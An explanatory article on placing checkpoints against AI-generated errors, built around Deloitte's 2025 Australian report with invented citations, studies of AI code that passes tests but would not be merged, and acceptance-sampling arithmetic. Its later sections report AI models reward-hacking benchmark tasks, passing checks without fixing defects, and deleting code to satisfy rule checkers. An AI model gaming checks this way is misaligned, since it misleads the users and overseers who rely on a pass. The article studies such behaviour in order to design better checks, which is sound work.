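# Checkpoints for catching AI-generated errors before they enter other products and decisions

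## What a checkpoint is and how AI errors reach other products

AI systems now write references, program code, data labels and whole reports that others build on. Any errors in this output carry over into whatever people or programs make from it. A checkpoint is a check between an AI system's output and its next use, and whoever runs it can release the output, hold it or send it back. People who rely on checkpoints tend to reason that if the output passed, it is safe to use. A report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025 illustrates how much that reasoning takes for granted.

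### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework. The framework consists of the rules and IT system that automatically penalise job seekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte issued a companion document, the Statement of Assurance, on 18 June 2025 and the 237-page final report on 4 July.

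Deloitte explained how it had used AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released. Near the end of the work, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house platform built on OpenAI models, for two tasks that Deloitte called "publishing related". They pasted in a summary of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on an earlier automated debt scheme, and asked for a shorter one. They also pasted in the source list and draft citations and asked the tool to complete the citations according to a style guide. The employment department had agreed to an AI tool for analysing program code. Deloitte later acknowledged it had not followed its own policy on telling the client about its use of AI.

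Using AI to complete citations introduced false references, according to correspondence that DEWR, the employment department, released under freedom-of-information law. These included a book that the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote, an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and a false title for a real article by Terry Carney. The court summary, in which AI probably also had a part, contained worse errors. It misspelt a judge's name and quoted the judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. The case number in the footnotes belongs to an unrelated migration case.

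All this got through at least two reviews. Deloitte wrote on 2 September that its staff had reviewed the AI output, correcting some errors and missing others. Six weeks later, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, signed an apology that is hard to reconcile with that account. It says that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion" (Deloitte, 2025). The client did the other review. On 1 July, three days before delivery, a department official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "initial formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers. The list did not include the invented works, which had no web addresses, so checking every link in the report would not have exposed them.

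Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. He told the Associated Press that he recognized the problem at once from the Crawford book, because he had never heard of it and its title suggested a subject outside her field (*Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, Castanet). He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review questioned Deloitte and the department.

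That same day, Deloitte told the department that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the journalist asked about the invented court quotation, which was in the body of the report. Deloitte then ran a fuller review under its chief risk officer and on 26 September delivered a new version with repaired citations and a rewritten court summary. The new version also disclosed the use of an AI tool for code analysis, which the client had already agreed to. Deloitte's covering letter doesn't mention any disclosure of the tools used on the citations. The department published the new version on 3 October and, according to the web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), replaced it with another corrected version on 3 February 2026.

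Deloitte and the department both maintain that the findings and recommendations stand. Rudge gave a reason to doubt this in Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. The second version sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more real ones, and he took this to suggest that the original claim had never been based on any particular source.

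The $290,000 in the headline of *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, by Paoli (2025), is the price of the whole contract in US dollars, not the refund. DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including tax, in a letter of 8 September 2025 that the department released. Finance officials told a Senate hearing in October that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587, according to the Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). That is about 22% of the contract price.

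*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes another case, in which a report on health staffing for a Canadian province allegedly cited nonexistent studies under the names of real researchers. In October 2026, Western Australia demanded a refund for a report on merging universities after readers found fake references and wrong sums, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). Outsiders found those errors too, according to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026), which credits "internet sleuths".

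### Defects, lots, escapes and downstream products

A defect is an error or unwanted content that the checkpoint is meant to stop. The invented book is clearly a defect, but other cases are less clear. After the story broke, the department checked the report's 141 footnotes and marked each source "Accurate" or "Review required". The second label covers works that do not exist, but also a missing co-author and a publication year that is off by one, so the number of sources marked "Review required" is a poor measure of how bad the report was. The people who run a checkpoint have to decide beforehand which errors it should stop.

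A lot is a set of outputs made under the same conditions and released or held back as a group. One example is the citations that the tool completed from one source list and one style guide. Crawford's non-existent book appeared in six footnotes of the final report, mostly with different page ranges, and Carney's false title appeared in three. A reader who finds one invented citation has good reason to distrust the others in the lot, because the same tool produced them from the same instructions.

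An escape is a defect that passes the checkpoint, either because nobody inspected it or because somebody inspected it and missed it. Deloitte's two accounts differ on which of these happened. The firm needs a better way of inspecting if staff reviewed the citations and overlooked the invented ones, but if they skipped the proper review, it first needs to make sure that inspection happens.

A downstream product is anything made using the AI output. Deloitte's report was downstream of the tool's citations, and others soon used the report in their own work. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) used it to urge the government to stop the compliance system. Brookes's news article, *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier*, drew on its international comparison. Both relied on findings that Deloitte still defends, so they aren't evidence of harm, but they show how quickly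 a report can spread beyond the control of the people who could correct it.

### Tests, monitoring and audits

Developers test a model before its release to measure how it performs on a set of tasks. Such a test might show that the model invents one reference in fifty, which would help a firm decide how carefully to check the model's output, but it would not show whether a particular footnote in a report is real.

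People who monitor a live system watch for signs of trouble with its outputs, such as a rise in complaints. They may learn of a problem within minutes, but by then the outputs have usually gone out. If they can stop an output before anyone uses it, they are running a checkpoint, whatever the process is called.

An audit after publication can be thorough. The department's footnote-by-footnote review found far more than its list of 1 July, but by then the department could only ask for corrections and money. If an official had done the same review on 1 July, it would have been a checkpoint, because the department could still have refused the report.

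The power to refuse was real, because the final payment depended on a report that met professional standards. But a checkpoint must also be able to delay the next step, and the timetable left little room for that. The department was to send its comments by the end of Wednesday, Deloitte was to deal with them on Thursday, and the final report was due on Friday. An official who discovered on Wednesday afternoon that a fair share of the footnotes needed work would have had to break the schedule to do anything about it.

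### Where to put one

The idea of a checkpoint comes from a food safety system called hazard analysis and critical control points. A critical control point is a step, such as pasteurising milk, where a control is essential to prevent a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. The producer sets a measurable limit for that step and holds back or reworks any product that falls outside it.

The choice is often between checking AI output early, before anyone copies it, and checking it late, in the finished product. Suppose an AI system writes a one-page research summary that includes one invented study, and ten teams each paste the summary into their own report. Suppose also that a reviewer catches the invented study eight times in ten, and that someone fixes every error a reviewer catches.

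An early checkpoint takes one review, before the teams receive anything. All ten reports are free of the error with probability 0.8 and contain it with probability 0.2, so the expected number of faulty reports is 10 × 0.2 = 2. Late checkpoints, one at the end of each report, take ten reviews. Each report keeps the error with probability 0.2, so the expected number is again 2. But if the reviewers succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten reports are clean is only about 11% (0.8¹⁰), and the chance that all ten are faulty is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰).

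| Placement | Reviews | Expected faulty reports | Chance that none is faulty | Chance that all ten are faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early only | 1 | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Late only | 10 | 2 | 11% | about 1 in 10 million |
| Early and late | 11 | 0.4 | 82% | about 1 in 50 million |

The early check takes much less review and repair work, but if it misses the error, every report will contain it. With late checks, some reports will almost certainly go out with the error, but at least one of the ten reviewers will almost certainly spot it. If that reviewer can warn the other nine teams, late checking works much better than early checking, but the warning can't reach those teams if nobody knows who used the summary.

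The comparison also depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers miss errors independently. Rudge recognised the invented book because he knew the author's field. Ten reviewers who all lack that kind of knowledge will tend to miss the error together, and in the extreme case the ten late checks give the same odds as the one early check while taking ten times the work.

The Deloitte case supports checking both early and late. Judging by the department's later list, Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance*, dated 18 June, appears to have already cited the non-existent Crawford book. Someone who looked it up then could have kept it out of the six footnotes in the final report sixteen days later. A reviewer with only the source list could have corrected the title of Carney's article, but would not have seen how Deloitte used it. The complaint that reached the department also objected that Deloitte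 had used the article to justify a modular redesign of the system, when Carney was arguing against "excessive restricted conditionality". Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic". A reviewer could judge who was right only by comparing the finished page with the article.

### From "it passed" to "it is safe to use"

The inference from a passed check to safe use needs some premises that people rarely state. Written out, it looks like this:

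1. The check tests for what would harm the user.
2. The inspected part is a fair guide to the rest.
3. When an inspected item has a defect, the inspector recognises it.
4. A later check catches what an earlier one missed.
5. People can find and withdraw whatever escapes.
6. Items that are sound singly are sound together.

C: Therefore, output that passed the check is safe to use.

Not every checkpoint depends on all six premises. The second is unnecessary if someone inspects every item, as is the fourth if the inspector never misses a defect. The fifth is a fallback that limits the damage when the output is unsound. The first and sixth are harder to do without, because more inspection of the same kind will not help if the inspectors are looking for the wrong thing or if the trouble only arises when someone combines the items.

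Deloitte's report tested most of these. The official who listed broken links on 1 July was checking whether the links worked, but readers needed the sources to exist and to support the text. On 22 August Deloitte corrected the four sources that the journalist had named and said the body of the report was unaffected, but the court quotation soon disproved this. If Deloitte's first account of the internal review is right, staff had some of the errors in front of them and missed them.

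Neither review caught what the other missed. The department wrote afterwards that it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance" from Deloitte, and a client who expects that has little reason to recheck every footnote. Invented references have also passed the successive checks of scientific publishing.

Withdrawal was slow, though many faulty papers and reports are never corrected at all. The corrected version went online three months after delivery and needed correcting again. Meanwhile, the Department of Finance had to find out how far the problem went. According to the Australian Financial Review article *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), it wrote to every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year and asked the firm how it had assured itself that similar errors did not "remain undetected elsewhere".

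The Western Australian report better illustrates the sixth premise. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays an investigation by The Guardian, says that in one merger scenario the report put costs at $514 million up to the first day and $145 million over the next five years, but gave the total as $399 million. The correct sum is $659 million. Deloitte had disclosed that it used AI for research, summaries and proofreading, but it is unclear whether AI had anything to do with the totals. A reviewer who checked only whether each figure was a plausible cost for merging two universities could have passed all three. The contradiction appears when someone adds up the costs, and this is an easy case because the reader knows which numbers belong together.

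## What the check tests for and what the user needs

Most checkpoints test something quick to observe that usually accompanies soundness, rather than soundness itself. They might check that a program passes its tests, a number matches a reference value, or the links in a report open. People who use the output assume that the check catches any error that would harm them. Often it catches only some of those errors, and sometimes it also rejects work that would have met their needs.

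### What a checker needs in order to notice a defect

A checker, whether a person or a program, needs the right information to notice a defect, and that information depends on the kind of defect.

| Defect | In a report | In a program | What the checker needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented item | A book nobody wrote | A call to a function that doesn't exist | A record of what exists |
| Real item misused | An article cited for a view it doesn't hold | A real function applied to the wrong data | The item and its use, side by side |
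| Omission | A missing warning | A requested step left out | A separate list of what should be there |
| True but unwanted content | A private address, a copied paragraph | Working changes to files nobody asked to change | A rule on what may appear and, for copied text, the possible originals |

Running a program usually exposes an invented function, because the program stops with an error when it reaches the call. If the program applies a real function to the wrong data, it runs to the end and prints a number. Similarly, a catalogue search doesn't catch a real citation that fails to support the claim beside it.

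A reviewer can confirm every sentence of an AI-generated medicine leaflet without noticing that a warning is missing, unless they have a list of the warnings it should contain. That list has to come from somewhere other than the AI system that wrote the leaflet, or it will probably omit the same warning.

Unwanted content is often correct, so fact-checking alone can miss it. A fact-checker would confirm that someone's home address is accurate and let it through. To stop it, whoever runs the checkpoint needs a rule against publishing private addresses.

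### Critical, major and minor defects

Factory inspectors commonly sort defects into three classes by their consequences. A critical defect could endanger someone. A major defect makes the product likely to fail or much less useful, while a minor one departs from the standard but hardly affects use. Inspectors normally accept no critical defects, few major ones and a larger number of minor ones. Without such classes, a count of defects gives little indication of how serious they are, which is the problem with the Australian department's catch-all label "Review required".

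Whether an error is classed as minor or major depends on how the output will be used. A wrong year is minor in a footnote but major in a dataset that a researcher uses to count publications by year. So the people who run a checkpoint have to know or guess what the downstream product is.

Two users of the same program can disagree completely about what a check should test for. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of programming tasks for testing AI models, announced in June 2026 by Cognition, a company that sells an AI coding agent. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, marked each requirement as a blocker or a non-blocker. A solution that fails a single blocker scores zero.

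One task asks for a single function that prints every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The text on the screen is the same either way, so this isn't a defect for the program's current users. The task still treats it as a blocker because it is a major defect for the people who maintain the code. If a developer later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line of the warning will go to the new destination.

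### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often automated tests and maintainers disagree about AI-written code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects. An AI model writes a change to the code (a pull request, or PR), and the benchmark counts the problem as solved if the change passes a set of tests.

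METR recruited four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 AI-written changes from five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. For each change, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or ask for more work, and gave their main reason. For the main analysis, METR sent them only changes that had passed the tests.

The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each change. METR concedes they could sometimes have guessed from the style, or recognised a human fix their project had already adopted. They knew the changes had passed an automated grader, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

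Maintainers' judgments are also an imperfect measure. When METR gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

After that adjustment, maintainers' acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The counts in METR's appendix put the pass rate at about 56%, so a gap of 24 points is equal to more than two-fifths of the passes. METR says roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The gap was also much wider for pytest (43 points) than for scikit-learn (18 points), but all the pytest changes were reviewed by a single maintainer, who may simply have been strict.

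Maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, such as verbose code or ignoring the project's conventions, for breaking other code, and for failing to fix the reported problem. The last two are plainly major defects that the tests missed. Whether poor quality is a major defect depends on who has to work with the code. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers complained more often that its passing changes hadn't fixed the problem. On many problems where the earlier model had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus fell short only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved that quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

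METR got very similar results when it counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so the findings probably aren't explained by maintainers being fussy about finishing touches.

METR notes that each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't show that the models couldn't have satisfied the maintainers. The maintainers worked without the automated tools they normally use, on old problems from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores was weak and depended on which models METR included. A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, finds that a flat line fits the merge rates better than a rising one, but five models are too few to settle whether the rates rose.

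The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Newer models solve almost all of the test problems. Claude Opus 5 solves at least 90% of those in SWE-bench Verified at every difficulty level, according to Vals AI. No later study appears to have had maintainers review such models' work under the same blinded conditions, but other judges have evaluated it.

On Senior SWE-Bench, a harder benchmark, Claude Opus 5 passed the behavioural tests on 62.1% of tasks in July 2026. Its score fell to 34.7% when bloated code and departures from the project's habits also counted against it, as Ehrenberg reports in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (2026). Those scores represent 59 and 33 of 95 tasks, so the stricter scoring removed about 44% of the passes. That proportion is close to METR's, but two AI models judged the quality and the tasks were different, so the similarity doesn't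 show that nothing has changed since Sonnet 4.5. The result suggests that better models haven't closed the gap between passing tests and writing code that a project would want.

Acceptance by a real project is also a proxy for what the user needs. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that AI agents claimed would make software faster. On the main workload, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. A user who needed a faster program would have been wrong to rely on the merge.

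### Right numbers from wrong calculations

A numerical answer looks easier to check than a piece of code because it can be compared directly with the right answer. Wu, Wang and Fan (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, tested how far one can trust a match. They asked AI models to analyze electricity networks by writing programs for pandapower, a simulation library. A program succeeded if it ran to the end and its answer matched that of a trusted reference program. Whole numbers and yes-or-no answers had to match exactly, while decimals could be off by about 1%.

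They then audited programs that had matched, to see whether each had carried out the requested analysis. False acceptance, in this audit, is the share of matching programs that had not done so. The auditors re-ran the programs and recorded which network each one loaded, what changes it made, how the solver behaved and where the printed answer came from. Two practising power engineers reviewed the suspicious cases, and the programs that raised no suspicion were examined separately.

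The audit compared two ways of producing the programs. The plain method returned error messages to the model and allowed up to three repairs. The full method also gave the model selected documentation and more targeted help with repairs. In 170 pairs, the same model had reached the right number on the same task with both methods. Among these pairs, the false acceptance rate was 34.1% with the plain method and 12.4% with the full one.

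Those pairs include only tasks that both methods solved, which were probably easier than average. In a broader sample of 610 matching programs from the full method, an estimated 81.5% had done the requested analysis, and the rest had reached the right number without doing it.

A faulty program can pass the check when its wrong answer falls within the tolerance. One task asks the model to add a parallel transformer, disconnect line 54 of a 200-node network and report the lowest voltage. The correct answer is 0.9861 of the nominal value, and with a tolerance of 1%, anything between about 0.976 and 0.996 passes. Voltages in a healthy network mostly stay within some 5% of nominal, so a program that failed to disconnect the line could easily produce an answer in that range. The errors that the auditors found included omitting changes, loading the wrong network, choosing the wrong solver, getting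 a sign wrong and reading from the wrong column of the results.

If the number is right, an engineer who wants only that number and never looks at the program again loses nothing. The error does harm when someone reuses the program on another network, or on the same network under a heavier load, where the forgotten line makes a real difference. Outside a benchmark, there is also rarely a reference answer to match, because an engineer who already had it would have little reason to ask for the program. The engineer is left with a weaker check, that the program runs and the number looks plausible.

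Wu and colleagues tried two ways of tightening the check. Making the tolerance ten times stricter removed about 40% of the wrong analyses and less than 2% of the right ones, a worthwhile trade-off where a reference answer exists. A set of automatic checks on the re-run programs detected about 90% of the wrong analyses, but fewer than half of the programs they flagged were wrong. The researchers would therefore use these checks to decide which programs an expert reads first, but not to approve or reject any.

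### Tests that reject sound work

A stricter check isn't always better. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark it had recommended as a successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Experienced software engineers, five to each task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. The audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation.

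Many of the broken tasks have overly strict tests, which check for details that aren't in the task description. A solution can meet every requirement in the description and still fail because it gives a function a different name. This happens because developers write the tests to confirm their own fix, and have no reason to allow for every other fix that would have worked.

Some tests had the opposite fault and passed incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter picked out, so faults in the other 445 tasks could have gone unnoticed.

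Benchmarks differ a good deal in how strict their tests are. METR showed its maintainers 31 changes, covering 27 problems, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one problem. METR hadn't chosen these changes at random, and people had already screened the benchmark to remove unfair tests.

Attempts to catch more defects can bring the unfairness back. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that of 14,446 AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's original tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed after other researchers strengthened the tests. These failures concern what the code does, not its style, so they all at first appear to be defects that the original tests missed.

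Shen and colleagues then examined 60 of the failing changes, all from the web framework Django. They reclassified eight as correct, seven because the new test required an internal detail of the official fix and one because the test was broken. They also found that three changes that had passed the stronger tests were wrong, which brought the total of wrong changes to 55. For 32 of these, an AI model judged that the original problem report might not require what the failing test checked. The 18.6% therefore probably overestimates the share of passing changes that would not do what a user needs, though nobody has worked out by how much.

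When a checkpoint rejects sound work, people lose time investigating the rejection. A developer may also make a good solution worse to satisfy the test. After enough false alarms, people tend to approve flagged work without checking it.

Who wrote the test also matters, now that developers often let the same AI system write both the code and its tests. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line program for which Claude wrote all the code and tests on a person's instructions. Errors that Claude fixed before saving (committing) its work to the project's history don't appear there, so Leith searched the session transcripts for places where a test failed, Claude edited something and the test then passed. An AI model sorted these episodes by cause, and a person checked every one that it classed as an error.

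Of the 105 times Claude generated code, 15 involved a real error of this kind. Four were in the code and eight were in the tests. In the other three, Claude had changed the code correctly but hadn't updated the tests that depended on it. So when a real error made a test fail, the code was at fault only about a quarter of the time. Someone who assumed that a failed test meant bad code would often have tried to fix code that was already correct.

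These are small numbers from one project, and some transcripts were lost because the software deletes them after 30 days. If Claude misunderstood an instruction and built the misunderstanding into both the code and the test, the test still passed. Leith's figures therefore cover only the errors that the tests caught, and can't show how many got through.

### When the AI system works towards the check

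A pass is most informative when whoever produced the output wasn't trying to pass the check. An AI system that revises its work in response to the check's results can pass either by fixing the errors in the output or by changing only what the check measures.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 programs, of which 60 are sound and 40 are defective. The check passes all the sound programs and 10 of the defective ones. Of the 70 programs that pass, 60 are sound, so a program that passes has about an 86% chance of being sound. This probability is the predictive value of a pass.

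Now the system revises the 30 programs that failed. Suppose 10 become sound, 15 pass without becoming sound, and 5 still fail. The number that pass rises to 95 and the number that are sound to 70, so the predictive value of a pass falls to 70/95, about 74%. The revision was worth doing because it produced ten more sound programs. But 25 defective programs now pass, up from 10, and anyone who watches only the pass rate will think quality has improved far more than it has.

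Training a model against a check has the same effect on a larger scale, because training reinforces whatever passes the check, whether or not it meets the user's need. Even without training, retrying until an output passes also lets more defects through.

When Wu and colleagues returned error messages to the models writing power-system programs, the share of programs that ran to the end rose faster than the share that gave the right answer. An error message indicates that a program stopped, so the models fixed what had stopped it, and many of the repaired programs ran without computing what was requested.

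The full method also allowed repeated repairs, including to programs whose numbers were wrong, yet its matching programs were much more often faithful to the request. It gave the models documentation for the library's functions, so they had a better chance of fixing the actual mistake.

Models can also exploit a check. Ehrenberg had to leave 12 of the 100 Senior SWE-Bench tasks out of the earlier ranking because at least one of the top models had "reward-hacked" them, meaning it had found a way to score without doing the task. He now runs each model three times and discards the reward-hacked runs, so he has to drop only five tasks. That is sensible for ranking models, but at a checkpoint each of those runs would have been an escape if nobody had recognised the trick.

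The scores on SWE-bench Pro also look odd in hindsight. The best result rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests would explain some of these passes. In other cases, the model may have supplied details the task never mentioned, perhaps because it had seen the original fix in training.

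People who design checks can look for such holes before an AI system finds them. Cognition asks each FrontierCode task writer to act as a lazy or hostile programmer and try to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The writer also produces a valid solution that differs from the official one, to make sure the check accepts it. In the later version, runs that consulted a published solution score zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

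Deletion is another easy way to satisfy a check. Removing code that breaks a rule eliminates the violation, but also the code's function. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents repaired code under a rule checker. Only some runs included a separate check for deletions.

Tests that an AI agent writes for its own work also need checking. FrontierCode runs them on the old, unrepaired code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't show that the change achieved anything. The check takes almost no extra work. In the study of merged speed improvements, it would have flagged 17 of 28 cases, because the accompanying tests also passed on the unimproved code.

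It also helps to keep some tests hidden, so that neither the AI system nor the people tuning it see the results until the final decision. Hidden tests become less useful as they are reused. If someone tells the system which hidden tests it failed and asks for another attempt, the system is then working to pass those tests, and the next decision needs new ones.

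## How many outputs to inspect

Even a check that tests for the right thing often covers only a small part of the output. A team with 10,000 AI-assigned labels may have time to look at a few hundred. How much the team can infer about the rest depends on how many labels it inspects, how it picks them and how many of their defects it recognises.

To isolate the question of sample size, this section assumes that the inspector picks items at random and recognises every defect in the sample. In practice, inspectors who miss defects need larger samples, and those who know where errors cluster can do better by looking there than by picking at random.

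### When no defect is allowed

The simplest plan is to release a lot only if the sample contains no defects at all. Suppose a share p of a very large lot is defective. A randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − p, so all n items in the sample are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The inspector wants a lot this bad to get through at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the sample size:

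n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a defect rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 2.9957 / 0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so the inspector needs 299 items. If all 299 are sound, the inspector can rule out a defect rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. This means that a lot with 1% defects would pass the inspection at most one time in twenty. The 95% isn't the probability that this particular lot is good, which also depends on how common bad lots are.

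Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. Conversely, by the rule of three, a sample of n items with no defects puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the defect rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, for samples of more than 30 patients. Someone who has read 60 AI-written summaries without finding an error can therefore rule out error rates above 5% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower rates.

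The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug safety staff apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved effect seem more common than it is. With a small sample, the limit is high simply because few cases have been checked.

The formula also assumes that the lot is very large. In a small lot, every sound item that the inspector sets aside leaves the defects more concentrated in what remains, so a clean sample becomes harder to get. If a lot of N items contains D defects, the exact chance that a sample of n is clean is

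C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, and with it the required sample shrinks somewhat.

| Lot size | Defects at a rate of 1% | Clean items needed to rule out that rate | Share of the lot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 95 | 95% |
| 500 | 5 | 225 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 3% |
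| Unlimited | – | 299 | – |

In a lot of 100, a defect rate of 1% means one defective item, and an inspector has to check 95 items to have a 95% chance of finding it. Above 10,000 items, the size of the lot hardly affects how many need checking. This surprises many people, who expect a sample to be convincing only if it is a sizable share of the whole.

### Reviewing 10% of everything

That expectation leads to rules such as "review 10% of everything". Suppose a team follows this rule and releases a batch when every reviewed item is sound.

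| Lot size | Items reviewed | Chance that a lot with 1% defects passes | Chance that a lot with 5% defects passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 90% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 35% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.003% | practically 0 |

The small lot gets very little protection, because it would still pass more than half the time with 5% of its items defective. For the large lot, the team reviews 1,000 items when 294 would have been enough to detect a 1% defect rate with 95% confidence.

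An example from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) shows a milder version of the problem. One plan samples 50 items from a lot of 1,000, and the other samples 25 from a lot of 500. Both samples are 5% of the lot, and a lot passes only if its sample has no defects. If 4% of the items are defective, the larger lot passes about 12% of the time and the smaller one about 35%.

The Deloitte report had only 141 footnotes, and six of them cited a law book that doesn't exist. An official who checked 14 footnotes at random, a tenth of the total, would have had roughly an even chance of finding at least one of the six. For a 95% chance, the official would have had to check 55. These figures leave out the report's other invented works, so the real odds of noticing a problem were better.

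There is a reasonable case for inspecting somewhat more items from a larger lot, since a wrong decision about it affects more items. In some models that balance the cost of inspection against the cost of a wrong decision, the optimal sample size does grow with the lot size, but only logarithmically, which is far slower than sampling a fixed percentage.

### Allowing a few defects

Under a plan that allows no defects, good lots will often fail. Suppose a lot has one defect per 1,000 items, a tenth of the 1% limit. A sample of 299 items will contain at least one defect about 26% of the time, and the lot will fail. Inspecting 773 items and allowing up to three defects gives the same protection against a 1% defect rate and passes the better lot 99% of the time, but it requires 474 more inspections.

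Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked out how to choose between such plans for the Bell System, the American telephone network, which bought and made equipment in large quantities. They developed the first version in 1924 and published the method in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). In their approach, called acceptance sampling, an inspector counts the defects in a random sample and accepts the lot if the count doesn't exceed a number fixed in advance.

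Suppose a plan inspects 125 items from a lot and accepts the lot if three or fewer are defective. In a large lot with defect rate p, the chance of finding exactly k defective items is C(125, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁵⁻ᵏ. The chance of accepting the lot is the sum of this for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

At a true defect rate of 1%, the four terms are 0.285, 0.359, 0.225 and 0.093. They add up to about 0.96, so the plan accepts about 96% of such lots. At 5%, the terms are 0.002, 0.011, 0.035 and 0.076, which add up to 0.124, so it accepts about 12%. Repeating the sum for other rates gives the following.

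| True defect rate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of acceptance | 99.6% | 96% | 76% | 48% | 26% | 12% | 5% |

A graph of these values is called the plan's operating characteristic curve. NIST, the American standards institute, describes this curve in *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* as the main tool for studying a plan. If the parties agree that 1% is acceptable, the 4% chance of rejecting a lot at that level is called the producer's risk. If they agree that 5% is unacceptable, the 12% chance of accepting a lot at that level is called the consumer's risk.

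With AI output, the producer is whoever runs the system and the consumer is whoever builds on the result, even if they work for the same company. Allowing fewer defects in the same 125 items lowers the consumer's risk but raises the producer's, and only a larger sample lowers both. The plan is less reliable when the true defect rate falls between the two agreed levels. At 3%, it is about as likely to accept the output as to reject it.

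A smaller sample doesn't always mean less work either, because somebody has to deal with the lots that fail. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, assumed that an inspector checks every remaining item in a failed lot and repairs or replaces the defective ones. For lots of 1,000 items, they set a 10% chance of accepting a lot with 3% defects and assumed that a typical lot had 0.45%.

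A sample of 75 with no defects allowed meets that standard, but 28.7% of typical lots fail. Inspecting the other 925 items in each failed lot adds an average of 265 inspections per lot, for a total of 340. A sample of 170 with two defects allowed meets the same standard, but only 4.2% of typical lots fail, and the average total falls to 205 inspections per lot. Samples larger than that add more inspections than they save. Allowing six defects, for example, requires a sample of 325.

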